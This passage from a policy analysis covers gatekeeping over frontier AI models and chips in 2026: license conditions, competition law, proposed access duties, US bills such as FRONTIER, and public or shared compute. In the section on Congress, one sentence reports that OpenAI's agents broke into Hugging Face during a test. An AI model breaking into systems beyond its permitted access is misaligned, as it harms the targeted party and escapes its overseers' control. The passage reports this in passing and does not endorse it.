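The license that came with the weights follows the MIT text closely but adds one condition. According to *GLM-5.3*, an analysis by the Italian technology company noze, a company that lets others run or fine-tune the model as a service must pass a security review by Z.ai before commercial use if it and its affiliates have had more than $10 billion in revenue over any twelve months. Z.ai decides what the review covers. The condition doesn't apply to companies that build the model into a specific feature of their own product, or that only pass requests to another host.

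Unlike K3's $20 million threshold, Z.ai's mainly affects the hyperscalers and other very large companies. They own the most chips and could take the most customers from Z.ai's own service.

The review is weak protection against attackers, because a criminal can download the weights and run them privately, and a small cloud company can host them without any review. It may still do some good, since a security failure at a very large host could affect many customers. But because Z.ai is free to decide the terms, it could also delay a competitor or ask for something in return. No public record yet shows how it has used that freedom.

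A developer can apply a gate like this to only some of its models. Z.ai released a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, under the plain MIT license. By September 2, users had downloaded it 441,348 times, compared with 94,403 for the full model, according to noze. Much of the difference is probably because the smaller model needs fewer chips. But if Z.ai's conditions became too strict, large hosts could offer the smaller version or another developer's model.

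### What survives of each theory

The theories of privilege don't fit weights and chips equally well, mainly because a lead in weights doesn't last as long and being refused chips is harder to get around than being refused weights.

| Theory | For weights | For compute |
|---|---|---|
| Rent-seeking | Companies should compete for early access, but only up to the value of a few months' lead | Companies should spend more, because a contract can secure chips for several years |
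| Foreclosure | A refusal hurts customers that need the newest model; others can switch to a competitor or an open model | A refusal can also hurt companies that already have the weights |
| Limited-access orders | Insiders keep their advantage only if the gatekeeper keeps giving them newer models | A coalition can keep outsiders short of chips for longer, though new factories weaken its control |
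| Clubs | Members share the cost of development until a copy lets them leave | Crowding gives even a fair owner a reason to limit use |

Suppose access is worth $1 million a month to each of ten companies, and only one can have it. If competitors catch up after four months, the prize is worth $4 million, and in Tullock's raffle the ten companies would together spend $3.6 million competing for it. A three-year chip contract worth the same amount each month would be a $36 million prize, and they would spend $32.4 million. Companies will therefore probably lobby harder over chip allocations and export licenses than for a place on a list of early users. But if members of the list automatically receive each new model, a place on it could be worth as much as the chip contract.

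Whether a company can be foreclosed depends on what it needs a model to do. A company that reviews documents can turn to GLM-5.3, but a security company competing to find flaws first may have no adequate substitute for Mythos. Free weights wouldn't help either company if a cloud company refused to rent it chips. Users can avoid that dependence only for older abilities. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier, so a determined user could run last year's abilities without a cloud company's permission.

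The theory of limited-access orders needs the largest change. A king could grant a salt monopoly once and rely on the merchant's gratitude for years. Early access to an AI model may be worth little by the following year, so a government has to keep granting access to new models. This gives the government repeated chances to reward or punish a company, but it loses that power if the developers it controls fall behind.

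Chips lose value too, but more slowly than models do. At the recent pace of growth, an owner that buys no chips for a year loses about 70% of its share of world capacity, while the price of a fixed level of AI ability falls by about 92%. Rental prices for existing chips even rose during the shortage of early 2026. In a shortage like that, control of chips lasts longer than control of any single model.

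## Rules proposed for fairer access

Many reformers want rules that apply before a developer refuses access, because competition cases are slow and narrow in scope. A company that loses access to a model feels most of the damage within months, but Besanson estimates that these cases take five to ten years. By then, nobody may want the model that a court orders a developer to share. Less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, an open model came close to matching it on one hacking test. Courts also deal with one practice at a time and have narrowed many of the relevant doctrines over the past forty years, according to *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*.

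### Essential facilities

Competition law already contains a duty to share, though a weak one. In 1912 the US Supreme Court ordered a group of railroads that controlled the bridges and terminals at St. Louis to admit other railroads on reasonable terms. Lower courts developed this into the essential-facilities doctrine. In a 1983 case about the telephone company AT&T, an appeals court said that a company demanding access must show four things:

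- a monopolist controls the facility
- a competitor can't practically build its own
- the monopolist has refused to share it
- sharing is feasible

Most frontier models fail the first test because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell strong ones. Mythos came closer to passing in April 2026, when security companies left off the list had no equally good substitute, but that changed long before a court could have ruled.

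Chip manufacturing fits the first two conditions better, because TSMC makes nearly all advanced AI chips and a competitor would need many years to catch up. The difficulty is feasibility, because when the factories are full, a judge can't give capacity to one chip designer without taking it from another.

The US Supreme Court wrote in 2004 that it had never recognized the essential facilities doctrine. It warned that forced sharing could discourage the owner from investing and competitors from building their own facilities, and that judges would have to set prices and terms.

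### Equal treatment by model developers

Besanson proposes four duties that a regulator would enforce against certain developers.

| Duty | What the developer would have to do | What it could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Equal service quality | Give outside apps about the same speed, reliability and limits as its own apps, and publish the figures | Offer volume discounts and block abuse |
| Disclosed routing | When its assistant picks a tool for a user, record the eligible tools, its choice and any commercial tie | Pick its own tool, unless it routinely does so when another is objectively better |
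| Fair terms | Treat customers in similar positions alike, and not punish those who also use other suppliers | Set prices strategically |
| Transparent tiers | Publish its reasons for restricting a model, admit everyone with a comparable legitimate need, and publish the technical conditions for wider release | Restrict a model for genuine safety reasons |

The first duty addresses harm that customers can't easily see. Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* describes a 2026 Anthropic policy that could silently worsen answers for users who seemed to be training competing models. Anthropic reversed it after researchers objected. If Anthropic had treated distillation as abuse, the exception for abuse might have allowed the policy, so disclosure would have helped users more than the promise of equal quality.

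Under the duty of fair terms, Anthropic might have had to explain why Windsurf's position differed from Cursor's before cutting Windsurf off. The duty on tiers would have helped outsiders judge the sudden release of Fable 5. If Anthropic had published its general-release conditions in April, outsiders could have checked whether the model's safeguards met them. The requirement to admit everyone with a comparable need is harder to apply, because a small security company may need a model as much as CrowdStrike does but be much easier to steal from.

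The duties would apply only where customers depend heavily on a model, switching is costly, the developer competes with its customers in several products, and there is evidence of discrimination. That evidence could be a measured quality gap above 0.1, or a restricted tier for which the tier gap multiplied by exclusivity exceeds 0.2, unless the developer is open enough about it. Besanson lists Google and OpenAI as meeting all four conditions, but their tier figures are 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 and 0.15 × 0.25 ≈ 0.04, so both would qualify only through the quality gap. The paper's figures for that gap are 0.27 for Google and 0.20 for OpenAI, but they come from a simplified model with assumed inputs, and nobody has measured the real gaps. Glasswing passed the 0.2 threshold in April, with at least 0.25 × 0.95 ≈ 0.24, although Besanson thought it met the conditions for the safety exception.

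The rules would cost money to monitor and could reduce investment, since developers build capacity partly to profit from their own apps. Besanson therefore suggests tolerating quality differences of 0.10 to 0.15. The paper gives an illustrative net benefit of $40 billion to $55 billion a year, but this figure has little support. For ChatGPT, for example, it multiplies 900 million users by an assumed harm of $18 each. For Google, the stated 5 billion users and $12 each would give $60 billion, but the paper's table lists $45 billion.

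### The British and European cloud cases

European competition authorities have focused on cloud computing, where they can already impose rules in advance. In July 2025 an inquiry group at the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded that competition between cloud providers was not working well. Customers rarely switched, partly because of technical barriers and fees for moving data out. The group recommended that the CMA consider giving Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status", which would let it set binding rules for each company. The recommendation imposed no duties by itself, and an investigation into that status can take nine months.

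In November 2025 the European Commission opened two investigations into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should count as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act, a law that sets rules for the largest digital platforms. It aimed to finish in about 12 months. A designated company has six months to comply, so on that timetable any new duties would begin around May 2027. The Commission also opened a third investigation into whether the law's rules, written mainly for consumer platforms, suit cloud computing.

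Both cases are mostly about customers who want to leave a cloud provider. The right to move data won't help a start-up if the other providers have already promised their chips to OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Separating infrastructure from models

Rep. Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington State, wants to eliminate the conflict of interest. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes her outline for a law that would let a company own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both. The law would also ban cross-shareholdings and exclusive bundling deals. Google would probably have to split its data centers from Gemini, and Amazon might have to sell its stake in Anthropic.

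A cloud company with no model of its own would have less reason to favor one developer over another, so regulators wouldn't need to measure its service as closely. However, Besanson considers separation a last resort because it destroys the savings from running the businesses together. Separation also might not have helped Windsurf, whose supplier was a model developer with a competing app, because both the model and the app could count as AI systems and the outline doesn't define an "AI company".

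A bigger weakness is that any company worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress to operate, and would have to renew it every ten years. The party in power could favor its supporters, as with New York's early bank charters.

### Reasons and court review for government restrictions

When the Commerce Department suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, its letter gave no details of the danger. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider a clear, temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), which organized the September letter about the secret framework, similarly proposes public safety standards, plus an emergency power, subject to prompt court review, for threats those standards don't cover.

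The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, would let the Commerce Secretary restrict a model for 45 days on a preliminary determination, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A 90-day order would require a written finding, and renewing it would require a new one. The Secretary would have to state the basis for each order and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could ask for a fast hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. The developer could then challenge the order in federal court.

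The June suspension lasted 18 days, within the 45-day limit. But the Secretary would have had to identify an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. If the concern was that the model would help someone build a cyberweapon, that help would also have had to be unavailable elsewhere. Weaker models reproduced the exploit in Anthropic's tests, which would have given the company a strong defense.

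Officials would have to use the procedure to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophe, but they could still avoid it by giving another reason, such as controlling exports. The Center for American Progress's proposal would close this gap because its safeguards would apply whichever legal power the government used.

Some supporters of the bill think its emergency power is too narrow. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent testing of AI, wants the government to be able to make companies fix known weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

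### Three proposals in Congress

By December 2026 Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
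| Who tests models | Licensed private organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
| Who decides on release | The developer, unless Commerce intervenes | The government, which must approve each advanced model | The developer, if the model meets government standards and Commerce doesn't block it |

Hashim and colleagues point out that MONITOR would turn the Trump administration's informal practice into a licensing law. Developers would gain a legal process but lose the option, at least on paper, of releasing a model without approval. SAFE AI would give the government the most direct knowledge of a model, because government staff would test it even before the developer used it internally. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) promises "due process" and limits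 the emergency power to serious and immediate dangers. That power would start almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months.

Under all three, officials who work for the president would still make the main decisions. An earlier draft of FRONTIER gave more of this power to judges. If a private tester found a model too dangerous, a state or federal attorney general could have asked a court to block it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. A separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing, although OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

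The proposals mostly cover whether a model is safe to release, but much of the dispute in 2026 was about who got access first. None of the nine sections in the July summary of FRONTIER covers how developers choose early users, so a developer could keep its partner list secret and still comply.

Anthropic's chief executive has proposed mandatory risk assessments and audits. David Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan regulatory capture that favors large companies, because start-ups couldn't afford the fixed costs, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). FRONTIER partly addresses this objection by tying duties to a developer's size. Only developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to pay for continuous outside assessment. Smaller developers of frontier models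 would mainly have to publish a report on each model and disclose serious incidents.

Large developers may also want rules that protect them from open models. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, told Tom's Hardware (*AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*) that many of the developers' safety concerns are sincere, but that the companies are commercially vulnerable to cheaper competitors. Large developers don't always ask for strict rules, however. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that a leaked draft bill from Anthropic was weaker than FRONTIER and might make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they are now.

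The November elections made it more likely that some law will pass. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the next House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). But President Trump has resisted measures that could slow the industry, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Only SAFE AI has a Republican sponsor so far.

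### Public computing for researchers

Rules about refusals don't help people who can't afford access. Konwinski, a co-founder of Databricks, writes that the universities behind many of AI's breakthroughs can now barely use the systems built on them. Marciniak (2026) writes in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that researchers without large clusters can study small models and efficient methods, but may be unable to check a company's claims about a frontier model. Cloud companies give universities free computing credits, but these can steer research toward subjects that suit the donors, and some researchers end up depending on the companies they evaluate.

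Governments have tried to supply the missing compute. In January 2024, the United States started a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers computing time. The European Union plans several "AI gigafactories", large data centers with about 100,000 advanced chips each.

| | Approximate size in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| NAIRR pilot at its launch | 5,000 |
| One planned EU gigafactory | 100,000, or more with newer chips |
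| SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 | 300,000 |
| Compute Anthropic used at the end of 2025 | 1.2 million |
| Compute Google owned at the end of 2025 | 5 million |

If a frontier training run takes 100,000 H100s three months, it would take a cluster of 5,000 H100s five years, even if no one else used the cluster. The smaller cluster would be much more useful for studying finished open models than for frontier training. With the 32-chip setup that Hyperstack used, it could run 156 copies of Kimi K3 at once. At $2 per chip-hour, the public would pay about $88 million a year for 5,000 chips and about $1.75 billion a year for 100,000.

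A gigafactory would be large enough to train a strong model, but universities would get only part of its capacity, because private investors are expected to supply much of the money and will want paying customers. Governments that buy chips during a shortage compete with other buyers for them. Whoever allocates public computing time also becomes another gatekeeper, though one that can publish its criteria and doesn't sell a competing model.

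Konwinski proposes a research commons funded by public money and donations, with frontier-scale compute. He concedes that it would not match the budgets of the largest companies, but says scarcity could push its researchers toward designs and safety methods that those companies overlook. It might, but researchers also need large experiments to find out whether a new design still works at scale. Even with public chips, universities would still need the developer's permission to inspect Mythos or any other closed model.

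### Shared ownership of compute

Users could also own a cluster together. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies the work of the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that communities had managed successfully, some for centuries. Ostrom found that lasting communities avoided ruining their shared resources by limiting membership, matching what people took to what they contributed, letting users change the rules, and monitoring one another. Many economists had expected users to ruin any shared resource, as herders would overgraze an open pasture.

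Sharing helps because researchers need many chips occasionally, not a few all the time. Suppose 20 universities can each afford 100 chips. A project that would take one university a year on its own chips could run on all 2,000 in about 18 days. If each university took one turn, each would use as much chip time as before, and most would get results much sooner.

The members would have to agree on whose project goes first and on penalties. Ostrom found that successful communities began with mild penalties and increased them for repeated or serious violations. A member that exceeded its quota might lose a week of computing time before facing expulsion. Members could also appeal to people they had chosen, whereas a developer's customers usually have to accept the developer's decision.

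Free-riding is a risk because a university could stay out, pay nothing and still read the results or download the model. Garrido-Merchán also says that the shortage of compute limits the whole approach. A cooperative of 2,000 chips gives its members more control but doesn't bring them near the frontier. So far, shared projects have tended to depend on public machines. The BigScience workshop, an international research collaboration, trained its open language model on a supercomputer that public authorities provided.

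### Hosting data centers in return for access

Countries without frontier developers could gain access to models by trading something those developers need. Leicht suggests that US allies offer American companies cheap or guaranteed electricity for data centers in return for a contract that always gives the country access to the best models. If a company broke the contract, the host country could cut off the power, and the company would be left with an expensive data center it couldn't use.

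Suppose the data center cost $10 billion and should last five years. Each idle day would waste about $5.5 million of that investment, so an 18-day cutoff like the one in June would cost about $99 million. That might stop a company from favoring other customers, but it would be less likely to make the company defy an export order, since defiance could bring heavy penalties at home. The company might also insist on a clause excusing it in that case. Leicht expects protection against export restrictions to come instead from American companies with billions invested abroad, which would lobby their own government against them.

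Carrying out its threat could also hurt the host, since its own hospitals and businesses may use the data center. The contract also needs to include the company that controls access to the model. Amazon may own the building while Anthropic decides who can use Claude, so a promise from Amazon alone wouldn't be enough.

Taxpayers or other customers have to fund any electricity subsidy, and Leicht acknowledges that the terms must be generous enough to make up for the risk of losing power. The host would also have to pay for strong security to protect the models' weights.

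### Safety, investment and concentrated power

Wider access can let in attackers and thieves, while narrow access leaves a few companies and officials with a great deal of power. Konwinski accepts that advanced AI could enable serious attacks but argues that openness also makes it safer, because more researchers can find mistakes. That is a good argument for letting many vetted researchers study a model, but a weaker one for publishing a dangerous model's weights, since nobody can take them back if the researchers find something alarming.

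Some limits on a developer's control over access don't require it to admit anyone else. Anthropic could have kept Mythos to 50 organizations in April and still published its criteria, given rejected applicants reasons and let an independent body hear appeals. Detailed criteria can help impostors prepare an application, so some checks would have to stay secret, but the appeals body could see those too. These measures would take time and staff, but they would make favoritism easier to detect without giving more organizations access to the model.

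The effect on investment depends on what a developer has to share. The developer in the earlier example kept $36 of every $100 it collected, after paying for chips, to put toward the cost of training. If a law forced it to give competitors the weights, they could undercut its prices until most of the $36 disappeared, and it might not train another model. If the law instead required it to serve competing apps at the same $100, it would keep the $36 and lose only the extra profit it could have made by weakening those apps.

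A shortage of chips is harder to fix with rules. If ten customers want 100 chips each and only 500 exist, equal treatment gives each 50, which may be too few for any of their projects. Leicht therefore wants data centers built faster, in the United States and elsewhere. But more chips would also let more people train and run dangerous models, unless cloud companies check what their largest customers are doing.

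Leicht also suggests making the world less vulnerable, so that developers have less reason to restrict their models. For cybersecurity, that means fixing software faster. Open-source maintainers already had more reports than they could handle, and restricting the model for another two months would not have given them more staff. Paying people to check reports and write fixes could make a wider release safer sooner, without anyone having to decide which companies deserve the model first.
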